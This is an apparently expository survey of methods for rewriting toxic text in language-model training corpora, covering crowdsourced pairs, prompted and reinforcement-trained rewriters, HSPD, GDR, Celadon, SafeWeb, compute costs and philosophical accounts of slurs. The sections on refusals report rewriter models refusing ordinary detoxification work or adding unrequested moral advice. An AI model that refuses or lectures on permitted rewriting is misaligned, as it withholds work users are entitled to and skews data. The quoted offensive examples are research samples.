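Logacheva and colleagues paid crowd workers to write civil versions of toxic sentences. They gave each of 21,000 sentences to three workers, who either rewrote it or chose "I can't rewrite the text". Other workers then checked whether each rewrite was close in meaning to the original and whether it still contained insults or swearing. The workers who wrote the rewrites earned money only for those that passed both checks. The process produced 20,437 rewrites of 12,610 sentences and cost $812.

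The remaining 40% of sentences had no rewrite that passed. Failures were more common in a set of online comments from Jigsaw, where only 3,054 of 7,000 sentences got an acceptable version, compared with almost 5,000 of 7,000 from Reddit. Many Reddit sentences needed only a swearword removed, but the Jigsaw comments were more often insulting in substance. Nobody could rewrite "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives", for example. Logacheva and colleagues left such cases out of the pairs, so a model trained on the pairs gets no examples where the right answer is to give up.

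The workers mostly made small changes, 1.36 per sentence on average, and shortened the average sentence from 12.1 words to 10.4. Some also corrected spelling, made colloquial phrases more formal and replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms, which the task did not require. A program that learned these habits would make a corpus more formal and less direct about death, as well as more civil.

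The researchers trained BART, a small model that turns one text into another, on these pairs. They then had language researchers judge 200 rewrites from each of several programs. The last column of the table shows each program's rewrite of "your types of examples are idiotic".

| Program | Civil | Meaning kept | Fluent | All three | "your types of examples are …" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting swearwords | 78.5% | 44.5% | 36.5% | 21% | (nothing) |
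| CondBERT | 93.5% | 25% | 61.5% | 15% | "very interesting" |
| ParaGeDi | 93% | 41.5% | 87% | 37% | "weird" |
| BART trained on pairs | 83% | 92.5% | 96% | 76% | "not good" |

CondBERT kept the meaning less often than a program that only deletes swearwords. This is a serious fault for training data, because a fluent sentence that makes the wrong claim teaches a model more falsehood than a sentence with a missing word. BART's lead is large, but the test favoured it somewhat, because the test sentences came from the same collection as its training pairs and the researchers had removed any that people could not rewrite.

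BART also removed less toxicity than CondBERT and ParaGeDi. *DetoxLLM* (2024) used disguised swearwords to test a model trained on these pairs, and the model left "cra&p" and "rub_ish" in place. Such spellings are common in web text, so a rewriter for training data has to recognise them.

*MultiParaDetox*, by Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko, later extended the collection method to more languages. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used the model GPT-4o-mini for all three of the workers' tasks on hate speech, producing 8,276 pairs. This is cheaper and spares people from reading the material, but the same model writes and checks the rewrites, so a kind of insult it doesn't recognise can pass every stage.

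### Asking a large model

A large language model can rewrite a sentence from instructions alone. *GPT-DETOX* (Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results were promising without examples, and with a few examples in the prompt the model did better than earlier systems on the ParaDetox test. Such a model can change anything in the sentence. It can reword a threat, drop a stereotype or add an explanation, and the developer can control which it does only through the wording of the prompt.

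Sometimes the model refuses to rewrite a sentence. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, gave 671 toxic sentences to Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and asked for civil versions. It refused 278 times with instructions alone and 213 times with five examples in the prompt. Their figures imply that 445 of the 458 answers it gave to the five-example prompt passed a toxicity classifier. In a training pipeline, a refusal leaves the developer with the original text or a gap. If no check catches it, the refusal message ends up in the training data.

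The prompt can also cause a rewrite to lose meaning. Yu and colleagues told the model to keep the original viewpoint and emotional tone, but also to remove or neutralise "politically sensitive material". In one of their five examples, the original text accuses the Catholic Church of being more welcoming to unrepentant rapists than to married gay people, and the rewrite is "The church is full of unrighteous people". This drops the comparison, which was the whole claim, and adds a new insult to churchgoers. A model that imitates this example will turn specific accusations into vague ones.

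### Rewarding civility and sameness of meaning

Yu and colleagues then trained the model for the task, in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on a fifth of the ParaDetox pairs, leaving out those whose two versions had a semantic similarity below 0.5. The model learned from only 2,011 pairs. The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a program scores them, so it needs toxic sentences but no human rewrites. For each sentence s the model wrote four candidates, and each candidate o received the reward

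R(s, o) = λ · NonToxic(o) + Sim(s, o)

NonToxic is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the candidate is civil, and Sim is its semantic similarity to the original. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each candidate with the others for the same sentence:

A = (R − mean of the four rewards) / (standard deviation of the four rewards)

Training raises the probability of a candidate's tokens if A is positive and lowers it if A is negative. The method limits the size of each change and penalises large departures from the model produced by the first stage.

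The best results came with λ = 5, which puts most of the weight on civility, and raising λ further did not help. At λ = 5, a rewrite with a civility of 0.98 and a similarity of 0.70 scores 5.60, while one with 0.90 on both scores only 5.40. The reward favours a small gain in civility even when the rewrite differs noticeably more from the original. Yu and colleagues suspect that the classifier in the reward misses some toxicity that the one in the final test detects, in which case the reward would not train the model to remove it. They also report that the trained model handles implied insults poorly because the training sentences contained few of them.

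On an automatic score that combines civility, similarity and fluency, the trained Llama model reached 69.6 out of 100, against 67.8 for the BART model from ParaDetox and 65.4 for the human rewrites. These differences mean little and don't show that a program writes better than people, because the score hardly separates poor rewriters from good ones. When Logacheva and colleagues used nearly the same score, CondBERT and ParaGeDi both got 62 and BART got 68, but human judges fully approved of 15% of CondBERT's rewrites, 37% of ParaGeDi's and 76% of BART's.

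The fall in refusals is easier to trust, since counting them doesn't depend on a similarity score. Reinforcement learning without the first stage reduced refusals from 278 to 99. Training also helped on a different set of toxic sentences. The classifier passed 71% of the trained model's rewrites, compared with 64% for the same model fine-tuned on all the pairs, and similarity was also higher.

### HSPD, a pipeline for training data

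The methods so far were mostly meant for comments. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces hierarchical semantic-preserving detoxification (HSPD), which is designed to produce text for training other models. It combines a prompt, a toxic model similar to MaRCo's anti-expert, and a ranking of many candidate rewrites. The rewriter in the paper's main experiments is Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters.

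The prompt instructs the rewriter to turn harmful content into "legal and reasonable content that conforms to human values". Its only example changes "this is a terrible fact" to "this is a bad fact". The prompt also supplies the opening words of the reply, which announce the result and probably make a refusal less likely. Shao and colleagues searched the rewritten text for refusals and found none. The prompt doesn't include an instruction to keep the meaning, so preserving it depends on the ranking at the end.

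The toxic model is a half-billion-parameter model, smaller than the rewriter but from the same family, trained on the hate speech that the pipeline was going to rewrite. It shares the rewriter's vocabulary, so the program can compare the two models' predictions token by token.

**The disparity.** Before each new token, the program measures the distance δ between the two models' probability distributions and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

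α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

If the models agree, δ and α are both 0. For δ = 1, the logarithm is 0.693 and α is 0.693/1.693, or about 0.41. For δ = 10, α is about 0.71. Shao and colleagues tried five distance measures and found little difference in the results. One of them, total variation distance, cannot exceed 1, so with that measure α never rises above 0.41.

**The choice of tokens.** The program next calculates how much more probable each token is under the toxic model:

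d_i = log p_toxic(i) − log p_base(i)

The program discards tokens with a negative d_i and selects the k tokens with the highest d_i, where k is α times the vocabulary size, but at least 10 and at most half the vocabulary. For example, if the toxic model gives "moron" a probability of 20% and the rewriter gives it 1%, then d_i is ln 20, or about 3.0.

The number of selected tokens, k, can be very large, although Shao and colleagues present this step as a way to leave harmless words alone. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the program selects about 61,000 at δ = 1 and about 13,000 even at δ = 0.1. Most of these can't be insults. They must be words that are merely more common in the hate speech collection, or that the smaller model predicts differently because it is small. MaRCo is partly protected against this because its expert and anti-expert are the same size and learned from the same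 kind of comments, so much of what they share cancels out. HSPD lacks this protection because it has no civil expert.

**The subtraction.** The program lowers the rewriter's logit s_i for each selected token, using the toxic model's logit t_i, and leaves the other tokens unchanged:

s′_i = s_i − α · |t_i|

This formula is not well founded. Adding the same constant c to all of a model's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by e^c. The absolute value of a logit therefore depends on a constant that doesn't affect the model's predictions. The invented example below uses two selected words and α = 0.41, then subtracts 8 from all the toxic model's logits.

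| Word | Toxic logit | Penalty | Toxic logit after subtracting 8 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "moron" | 6 | 2.46 | −2 | 0.82 |
| "fool" | 2 | 0.82 | −6 | 2.46 |

In both versions, the toxic model assigns "moron" about 55 times the probability of "fool". In the first, the formula suppresses "moron" more, as intended. In the second, it suppresses "fool" more, which steers the rewriter towards the harsher word.

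Removing the absolute value would fix the order of the two words, but the constant would still affect only the selected tokens, so it would change how strongly the program suppresses them as a group. MaRCo avoids this because it subtracts the anti-expert's logits for every token, so a constant added to all of them cancels. The constant also cancels in ordinary contrastive decoding, which Shao and colleagues adapted, because every token still under consideration gets the same treatment.

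The formula can still work in practice. Training leaves each model with some particular constant, and if the toxic model's likely tokens have large positive logits, they receive the largest penalties. Something like this may have happened here, since a model trained on the resulting text was less toxic than one trained on text from the prompt alone. But the strength of the effect depends partly on the constant the toxic model happens to have, so a developer who switched to another toxic model would have to test the formula again.

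A sounder penalty would be α · d_i, which uses the difference in log-probabilities that the program has already calculated. For "moron", the penalty would be 0.41 × 3.0, or about 1.23. This would make the word about 3.4 times less likely relative to the unselected tokens, a ratio that no constant could change. Shao and colleagues did not test this version.

The rewriter then produces 18 candidates for each original sentence, three at each of six temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. The temperature τ divides the logits before softmax. A low temperature keeps the rewriter close to its most probable wording, and a high one gives more varied wording and more mistakes.

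**The ranking.** Detoxify gives each candidate a toxicity score, and an embedding model measures its semantic similarity to the original. The program keeps the candidate with the highest value of

Score = λ(1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) · similarity

Shao and colleagues set λ, the weight on low toxicity as opposed to similarity, to 0.5. A candidate with a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.80 then scores 0.875 and ranks above one with 0.20 and 0.90, which scores 0.85. The two tie at λ = 0.4, and at λ = 0.3 the order reverses, with scores of 0.845 and 0.87. The reward that Yu and colleagues used corresponds to a λ of about 0.83 on this scale, so they accepted much larger changes of wording to reduce toxicity.

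The ranking has no minimum civility requirement. An exact copy of the original has a similarity of 1, so if its Detoxify toxicity score is 0.20, it scores 0.90 overall and ranks above both earlier candidates.

The pipeline also doesn't require a minimum similarity in meaning between the original and the rewrite. In one published example, a profane complaint about foreigners became "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on", which reverses the writer's view. In another, the pipeline replaced a slur but kept the conspiracy theory, producing "the Jews have taken control".

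Shao and colleagues also tested the parts of the pipeline separately. With the prompt alone, the average similarity between original and rewrite was 0.845. Choosing the best of three candidates raised it to 0.866, and adding the subtraction raised it only to 0.869. The subtraction reduced toxicity when the rewriter had 3 billion parameters, but with 7 billion it had almost no effect and slightly lowered the quality of the text. A developer with a larger rewriter could probably leave out the toxic model and keep only the prompt and the ranking.

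## How is a whole corpus sorted and rewritten, and what does it cost?

Most corpus pipelines score every text, leave the majority unchanged and send the rest to a rewriter. If the rewriter is as large as the model in training, rewriting a whole corpus takes about two-thirds as much computation as the training itself. Rewriting only a flagged 3% takes about 2% as much computation as training, but finding that 3% can take far more than rewriting it, depending on the classifier. Three pipelines from 2024 and 2025 show how much the procedures differ.

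### Generative Data Refinement: rewrite everything

The formal aim from the first section, to pass a test h while keeping the distance Δ from the original small, comes from Generative Data Refinement (GDR), a method by Jiang and colleagues. The aim covers any fault a program can check for, and Jiang and colleagues also used GDR to remove personal information from sentences and code.

In their detoxification experiment, no program calculated h or Δ during the rewriting. The rewriter was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with a prompt, and the instructions in the prompt stood in for both. The researchers measured toxicity with Perspective API afterwards. Unlike HSPD, which ranks 18 candidates, GDR accepts whatever the model writes first. The prompt has three steps:

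1. List every true fact about the world in the text.
2. Turn each fact into a quiz question with a short answer, such as who played James Bond in *Goldeneye*.
3. Rewrite the text in a neutral form that keeps those facts, as much other detail as possible and the colloquial flavour, without adding opinions or commentary.

For the sentence about the bridge, the model might list the 2019 closure and the rusted deck, write the quiz question "When did the bridge close?", and then write the civil version. This order probably helps because the list of facts is already in the model's context when it starts the rewrite. However, the model itself has to identify what is true, and it may leave out a fact that was missing from its training data, such as why a local bridge closed. The quiz questions were later used to test whether a model trained on the rewrites had learned the facts.

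Jiang and colleagues applied the prompt to 100,000 post-and-reply pairs from 4chan's politics board. The average toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 of conversations that Gemini generated from scratch. Because the original average was only 0.19, at most 38% of the texts scored 0.5 or more, so GDR rewrote many messages that an ordinary filter would have let through.

The rewrites were much more varied than the invented conversations. The rewrites scored 0.0038 on a measure of how many two-word sequences a pair of texts shares, almost the same as the original messages (0.0037), while the invented conversations scored 0.012. This is a good reason to rewrite real text instead of asking a model for clean text on the same subjects.

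### Toxicity of the Commons: sort first, then warn or rewrite

Arnett and colleagues rewrite only the worst texts. They had Llama 3.1 score 2 million samples from old books and newspapers, using a prompt that they had refined against a handful of texts scored by hand. They then trained Celadon, a classifier with about 140 million parameters, on roughly 640,000 of those samples. Celadon gives a text a score from 0 to 3 in each of the five categories, and the total decides what happens next:

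- **Untouched:** a total of 0 to 3, with no category above 2.
- **Mild:** a total of 4 to 6, or a single 3 with zeros elsewhere. The text gets a content warning.
- **Toxic:** a total of 7 or more. A language model rewrites the text.

Two invented texts show how the rule works. One is a newspaper editorial that calls a group of immigrants vermin and urges readers to burn down their houses. The other is a travel book whose author mildly remarks that the locals are lazy, their women deceitful and their religion childish, and hints that the disabled beggars are exaggerating.

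| Text | Race or origin | Gender or sexuality | Religion | Ability | Violence | Total | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | Warning |
| Travel book | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 | Rewriting |

The editorial is clearly worse, but two categories can contribute at most 6 points, so a text must offend in at least three to be rewritten. The call to burn down houses therefore stays in the corpus word for word, under a warning. Arnett and colleagues chose lenient thresholds because overcorrection would destroy the historical character of the texts and because both Llama and Celadon can give scores that are too high. Those reasons explain the high threshold but not why the scores are added together. Rewriting every text with two scores of 3 would include the editorial and still leave most of the corpus as written.

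Llama 3.1 writes both the warnings and the rewrites. It receives definitions of the five categories but not Celadon's scores, so that its assessment is independent. A warning explains, in the language of the text, why the content may be harmful. If Llama finds nothing harmful, it writes a note to that effect, which also stays in the corpus. For a rewrite, it must remove the toxicity while staying as close as possible to the original style, tone and choice of words, and list its changes. If it finds nothing toxic, it returns the text unchanged. This second check is useful because Celadon makes many mistakes. Its accuracy, weighted to account for how rare high scores are, was between about 70% and 75% in the five categories.

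### Did the released corpus get this treatment?

Arnett and colleagues designed the pipeline for Common Corpus, an open collection of about 2 trillion tokens from the French company Pleias. Accounts of the finished corpus disagree on whether Pleias rewrote harmful text or only removed it. Stasenko, a Pleias co-founder, wrote in *Announcing Common Corpus* that the company had built a pipeline "to remove or synthetically rewrite" harmful content. The AI Alliance, an industry group, also describes both removal and rewriting. But Hugging Face's *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* and the description that Pleias publishes with the data mention only removal. The fullest account, *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), describes Celadon as part of a pipeline for filtering the historical texts and does not mention rewriting toxic ones.

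Pleias therefore seems to have removed the most toxic texts and may have rewritten some, but there is no published count, so Common Corpus is not good evidence that rewriting works at scale. Langlais and colleagues did use a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to rewrite some of the corpus, but they did so to correct scanning errors. On badly damaged pages, the model can produce new text instead of corrections.

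### SafeWeb: recontextualise the mild cases

Maini and colleagues ran their pipeline at scale. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. They scored each page for harm from 0 to 5 with a 7-billion-parameter language model and a smaller classifier, and kept the higher score. Using the higher score catches more harmful pages but also gives more harmless ones a score above 0.

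| Score | Examples from the scoring instructions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Unchanged |
| 1 | "Damn", casual mentions of alcohol | Recontextualising |
| 2 | Minor personal insults, amateur medical advice | Recontextualising |
| 3 | Stereotypes without aggressive intent, moderate violence | Recontextualising |
| 4 | Slurs, strong profanity, conspiracy theories | Refusal dialogue |
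| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats | Refusal dialogue |

In a refusal dialogue, a user asks for something harmful that the page suggested, and an assistant declines and explains why. Maini and colleagues then had a model turn these dialogues into short educational articles about ethics. Neither format is meant to preserve what the page said. SafeWeb, the recontextualised part, therefore consists mostly of pages that were mildly rude or about a disturbing subject, while the slurs and hate speech that usually motivate detoxification were handled separately. This limits what training on SafeWeb can show about rewriting hate speech.

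Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did the rewriting for SafeWeb and produced more than 100 billion tokens. For each page, the software picked a prompt at random. Maini and colleagues mention 12 prompts but print seven: a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a TED-style talk, a conversation between parent and child, a conversation between two friends, and a YouTube video for children. All seven call for text that is aimed at children of about 11 to 14 or has them as speakers. Most require the model to keep every core idea, explain why a sensitive idea is sensitive, and make each sentence safe when read on its own. The sentence about the bridge contains a minor personal insult, so it would probably score 2 and might be rewritten as a podcast episode.

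The wording of the prompts took several attempts. Early prompts for a high-level overview with a disclaimer led the model to leave out key details. Prompts for a script that a teacher could read aloud preserved more of the facts.

### Counting the computation

Researchers usually estimate compute by counting floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A model with N parameters does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, or 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter and takes about 4N more operations per token. Training on T tokens therefore takes about 6NT operations.

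Jiang and colleagues put the cost of GDR at roughly a third of a full training run on the same data, in the worst case. That is 2NT divided by 6NT, for a rewriter of the same size as the model in training. But it counts only one pass over the text. A rewriter has to read the original and then write the new version, and each token costs about 2N operations in either case, so both should count. Suppose the rewriter has M parameters, its output is r times as long as the original, and it rewrites a fraction f of the corpus. As a share of the cost of training on the original corpus, rewriting then costs

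f × (M/N) × (1 + r)/3

If the rewriter is the same size, produces output of the same length and rewrites everything, the share is two-thirds, twice the published estimate. GDR's prompt raises the share further, because the model also writes out the facts and the questions. If an exchange of 100 tokens yields 60 tokens of facts and questions and a rewrite of 100 tokens, r is 1.6 and the share is 87%. The instructions run to several hundred words but add little compute, because they are the same for every text and the software can process them once and reuse the result.

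A larger rewriter also takes more computation. Maini and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter rewriter to prepare text for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. If the original pages were about as long as the rewrites, making SafeWeb took about three times as much computation (8/1.7 × 2/3) as training the smaller model on it once.

In absolute terms, that is about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations. Langlais and colleagues trained a model with 350 million parameters on about a trillion tokens, which is 2.1 × 10²¹ operations. This took 2,944 chip-hours on Nvidia's widely used H100. At the same speed, SafeWeb would have taken about 4,500 chip-hours, or roughly $13,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. The true cost was probably higher, because writing one token at a time uses a chip less efficiently than training does, but it is still modest for a company that trains language models.

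A developer can spread the cost over several training runs, because the rewritten corpus is reusable. Using a smaller model as the rewriter also lowers the cost. In the experiments on personal information, small models without extra training caught nearly as much of it as Gemini 1.5 Pro but altered far more harmless text. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, a model with 8 billion parameters caught more personal information than Gemini 1.5 Pro and altered less harmless text. Jiang and colleagues did not try this with toxic text, where it is harder to say what a correct rewrite looks like.

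### Rewriting only the flagged 3%

Rewriting less text saves the most compute. The table shows the compute needed, as a share of the training run, when the model and the rewriter each have 8 billion parameters. The figures are for rewrites as long as the originals and exclude the rewriter's instructions.

| Procedure | Finding the text | Rewriting it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite everything | 0% | 67% | 67% |
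| Large model reads everything, then rewrites 3% | 33% | 2% | 35% |
| Classifier of Celadon's size reads everything, large model rewrites 3% | 0.6% | 2% | 2.6% |

If a large model searches the corpus for offensive text, almost all of the compute is spent on reading harmless text. A small classifier avoids most of that compute, which is why Arnett and colleagues trained one, called Celadon. On a single H100, Llama took 205 minutes to score 100,000 samples and Celadon took 5.

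The historical books and newspapers in Common Corpus make up about 93 million documents. At those speeds, scoring one sample from each would take about 3,200 hours with Llama, more than Langlais and colleagues used to train their smaller model. With Celadon, it would take 78 hours. The documents average about 9,500 tokens, so scoring all of the text would take much longer with either program.

### When the rewriter refuses

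Other models also refuse to rewrite toxic text, as Llama 3.1 did with many of the sentences that Yu and colleagues gave it. In the largest comparison of refusal rates, *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to detoxify texts from three English collections while preserving their meaning. The refusal rate ranged from 2.7% to 32.5% and depended on the text as much as on the model. Mixtral, an open model, refused 3.7% of the sentences from ParaDetox but 32.5% of those from HateXplain, which contains many more names of social groups.

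These rates include answers that rewrote the text but added moral advice, so outright refusals were rarer. When the task is only to rewrite, the advice is a fault too, because it would end up in the training data. Another language model did the counting, and on a test set of 200 answers it agreed with one human annotator 83.5% of the time, compared with 94.5% between two humans. The nine models are old, and newer ones may refuse more or less often.

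Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Maini and colleagues report how often their rewriters refused. *LLM in the Loop* used GPT-4o-mini because it refused less often than the larger GPT-4o, and tried again with a more detailed prompt when the model refused. *SynthDetoxM* (2025), a collection of rewrites in several languages, used a separate classifier trained to find refusals so they could be removed.

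Im and colleagues propose translating English text into Chinese, detoxifying it there and translating it back. With GPT-4o-mini, this cut the refusal rate on HateXplain from 11.8% to 1.1%. But it adds two translations to every rewrite, each of which can change the meaning. Im and colleagues suspect that models refuse Chinese text less often because they are worse at recognising toxicity in it. If so, they may also miss some of the toxicity they are meant to remove.

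If 3% of a corpus is flagged and the rewriter refuses 10% of that, the refused text is only 0.3% of the corpus, but it isn't a random sample. For nearly every model, the refused texts were more toxic than average. Im and colleagues also found that nationality came up 1.63 times as often among the refusals as in the data, religion 1.49 times and political ideology 1.36 times, while gender came up only 0.81 times as often. Swearwords mattered less. A developer who discards whatever the rewriter refuses will therefore lose proportionally more text about nationality, religion and politics, including any facts in it.

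## Can tone be separated from what a sentence says?

Many offensive sentences, but not all, can be stripped of their tone without changing what they say. A rewriter can drop an insult attached to a fact, and it can usually replace a slur with a neutral word for the same group. Other sentences make a claim that is itself contemptuous, so removing the contempt changes the claim. Philosophers have long disagreed about how to distinguish tone from content, and since about 2000 they have argued mostly about slurs.

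### "Dog" and "cur"

The German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished the thought a sentence expresses, or its propositional content, from the colouring of its words, meaning the feelings and images they call up. His example was the pair "dog" and "cur". "A cur barked all night" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "A dog barked all night", but "cur" adds disgust or contempt for the animal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* gives the parallel case of "Limey", once a slur for English sailors and later for the English in general. On Frege's view, "Mary is a Limey" is true whenever "Mary is English" is.

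If Frege was right, a rewriter only has to replace each coloured word with a plain one that preserves the sentence's truth conditions, the circumstances in which it is true. One way to check a replacement is to imagine someone replying "That's false". A person who says this about "Mary is a Limey" denies that Mary is English but doesn't challenge the contempt for the English, so the contempt seems not to be part of the claim.

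Frege's account of colouring has few defenders today. He thought colouring was subjective because each hearer supplies it. Michael Dummett objected that meaning can't be private, since speakers convey it to listeners. Another objection is that "Limey" is insulting even when the speaker likes the English. A follower of Frege could reply that a word has a negative colouring if it inclines most competent hearers to think badly of its target. This version suits language models better, because a model can learn colouring only from habits that many writers share, such as the other words they use around "cur".

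### What a slur adds to a neutral word

*The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* (Stojnić and Lepore, 2025) takes its examples from the Harry Potter novels, where "mudblood" is an extremely offensive word for a witch or wizard with non-magical parents and "muggle-born" is the neutral term. Philosophers disagree about what the sentence loses when a rewriter changes "Hermione is a mudblood" to "Hermione is muggle-born".

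*The expressive dimension* (Potts, 2007) treats contempt as a separate layer of meaning that does not affect whether a sentence is true. Potts represents it as ⟨a I b⟩, where I is a range between −1 and 1 that describes person a's attitude to person b. The full range [−1, 1] stands for indifference, and a narrower range stands for a stronger feeling. When Draco insults Hermione by calling her a mudblood, the range for his attitude to her might shrink from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0]. A neutral version of the sentence states the same fact about her without changing the range, so it doesn't express his contempt.

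A rewriter could try to keep the feeling by describing it, as in "Draco despises Hermione", but Potts observes that speakers are "invariably hard-pressed" to paraphrase words that express feeling. *Descriptive ineffability reconsidered* (2016) questions whether this difficulty marks a special kind of meaning, since people also struggle to paraphrase "the" and "but". Factual content is easier to carry over, and McCready (2014) argues in *Expressives and Expressivity* that truth-conditional content is always translatable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Potts's scale doesn't capture what is peculiar to a slur, which demeans people as members of a group. Draco could express the same dislike by saying "Here comes Hermione" in a sneering voice.

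In *Inflammatory Content*, Hom (2025) defends the opposite view, that the contempt is part of what the sentence claims. In his 2008 version, a slur means roughly that someone ought to suffer certain kinds of discrimination for having certain bad qualities, all because of belonging to the group. Calling Hermione a "mudblood" might then mean that she ought to be kept out of the best school of magic for having impure blood, all because she is muggle-born. Nobody deserves such treatment for their parentage, so "Hermione is a mudblood" is false, while "Hermione is muggle-born" is true. On this account, the rewriter has replaced a false claim with a true one, which may make better training data but isn't a faithful paraphrase.

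Sentences about belief support Hom's view. "Draco believes that muggle-borns are mudbloods" attributes a prejudice to Draco, but replacing the slur with the neutral word gives the trivial "Draco believes that muggle-borns are muggle-born". Negated sentences count against his view, because "Hermione is not a mudblood" would be true and harmless if the slur made a false claim, yet it still insults muggle-borns. Hom answered that the negated sentence only suggests the prejudice. But speakers can normally take back a suggestion, and adding "I don't mean to disparage muggle-borns" does not take back this one.

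Camp (2014), in the draft paper *The Semantics of Slurs*, proposes that a slur both classifies someone as a member of a group and commits the speaker to a demeaning perspective on that group, a whole way of thinking and feeling about its members. She gives practical reasons for separating the two. If someone uses a slur in a bet that a firm will hire a member of some group, the firm's choice settles the bet, whatever anyone thinks of the group. If a bigot outside a burning building uses a slur to report how many people are inside, the listener can and should take the head count from the report. A neutral version keeps the head count and drops the perspective, which is what a developer would want. In the sentence about Draco's belief, though, the perspective is what is being reported, so a rewriter that drops it removes the content of the sentence.

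Anderson and Lepore (2011), in *Slurring Words*, argue that a slur and its neutral counterpart have the same meaning. They say slurs offend because people, usually members of the targeted group, have prohibited them. This would explain why a slur can offend even in quotation marks, where a word normally doesn't contribute its meaning to the sentence. For example, "'Italian' has seven letters" isn't about anyone's nationality. On this view, a sentence rewritten with the neutral word keeps everything the original said and only avoids breaking the prohibition. Anderson and Lepore also doubt that statements such as "muggle-borns are mudbloods" are any less trivial than other statements linking two synonyms.

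Prohibition can't be the whole explanation. In a society where everyone accepted a prejudice, perhaps nobody would object to the slur, yet it would still demean its targets. Camp adds that people also prohibit swearwords, but hearing one doesn't make bystanders feel implicated the way hearing a slur does.

Lepore has since changed his view. He and Stojnić now argue that slurs offend because of their sound and spelling, which have acquired a shifting set of bad associations over time. Part of their evidence is that "Hermione is a mudblood, and I love mudbloods!" does not contradict itself, whereas "two weeks, but not a fortnight" does. They also describe cases in which people were offended although nobody used a slur. A doughnut company in Australia, for example, used doughnuts as letters in the word "congratulations", part of which happened to look like a racial slur, and the company apologised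 after an outcry. Hom objects that racists have used "Monday" as code for a slur it does not resemble.

Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, replies that a theory can combine several explanations. In hers, contempt is part of the slur's meaning, while stereotypes, the history of oppression and the taboo on the word add to the offence. This seems the most plausible position, because what made a doughnut advertisement upsetting need not be what makes a bigot's remark contemptuous.

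| Account | What the slur adds to the neutral word | What "Hermione is muggle-born" loses |
|---|---|---|
| Frege | Associated feelings and images | Those associations, but no part of the thought |
| Potts | An expression of the speaker's feeling | The expressed contempt |
| Hom | A claim that the person deserves mistreatment | That claim, which was false |
| Camp | A commitment to a demeaning perspective | The perspective |
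| Anderson and Lepore | Nothing in meaning | Only the breach of a prohibition |
| Stojnić and Lepore | Associations with a sound or spelling | Those associations |
| Jeshion | Contempt in the meaning, plus stereotypes, history and taboo | All of these |

When a sentence simply refers to someone, the choice of theory makes little practical difference, because under every theory the rewrite still identifies the person's group. The choice matters more in reports of what people believe or say, where always substituting the neutral word will produce trivial or misleading sentences. The neutral word also hides the writer's attitude, which may be a clue to the writer's reliability.

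### Judgements, assumptions and sarcasm

Many slurs have a neutral counterpart, but some evaluative words do not. "Cruel" and "cowardly" both describe and evaluate, and philosophers call the ideas they express thick concepts. Calling someone cruel means saying that they cause suffering and are wrong to do so. The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested that slurs sometimes work this way too, and that people who don't share the prejudice can recognise "truths objectionably couched" in them.

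Thick words, which both describe and judge, are hard to make neutral. Suppose a history book mentions "the general's cowardly retreat". If a rewriter deletes "cowardly", the text no longer explains the retreat. "The general retreated out of fear" keeps the motive and drops the blame, but a sensible general may also retreat out of fear of losing an army. "Cowardly" implies that the fear was greater than the danger justified, which partly describes the situation and partly judges the general. Since the word isn't abusive, a rewriter would do best to keep it.

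A sentence can also presuppose a claim, or take it for granted. "Has the mayor stopped lying about the bridge?" presupposes that the mayor has lied, and neither "yes" nor "no" denies it. Rewriting the question as "Has the mayor become more open about the bridge?" removes that accusation, which could be true or false. A faithful version has to state it: "The mayor made false statements about the bridge. Does she still make them?" Philippe Schlenker has proposed that slurs also work by presupposition. However, someone reporting another person's words can cancel an ordinary presupposition by adding a denial, as in "Frank said that John stopped smoking, but John has never smoked", while no such addition cancels a slur.

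Some claims are only implied. The philosopher Paul Grice imagined a professor whose reference for a philosophy student praises only his English and his attendance. Readers infer that the student is bad at philosophy. With sarcasm, they infer the opposite of what the words mean, as in this invented example: "What brilliant inspectors we have! They spotted the rust as soon as the deck fell in." A rewriter that takes this literally will keep the praise, and the new model will learn that the inspectors were brilliant. The faithful civil version is "The inspectors did not notice the rust until the deck fell in."

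### Five kinds of offensive sentence

Whether a sentence has a faithful civil version depends on where the offence lies. The examples here are invented.

| Kind | Example | Civil version | Is it faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult attached to a claim | "The bridge closed in 2019, you moron." | "The bridge closed in 2019." | Yes |
| Slur used to refer | "A Limey designed the bridge." | "An English person designed the bridge." | Yes, on most accounts |
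| Evaluation | "The mayor is a moron." | "The mayor has poor judgement." | Partly |
| Hateful claim | "Regrettably, people from the north bank are born dishonest and should not be allowed to vote." | None | No |
| Quotation or discussion | "'Limey' was once a slur for English sailors." | The original | Yes, because it needs no change |

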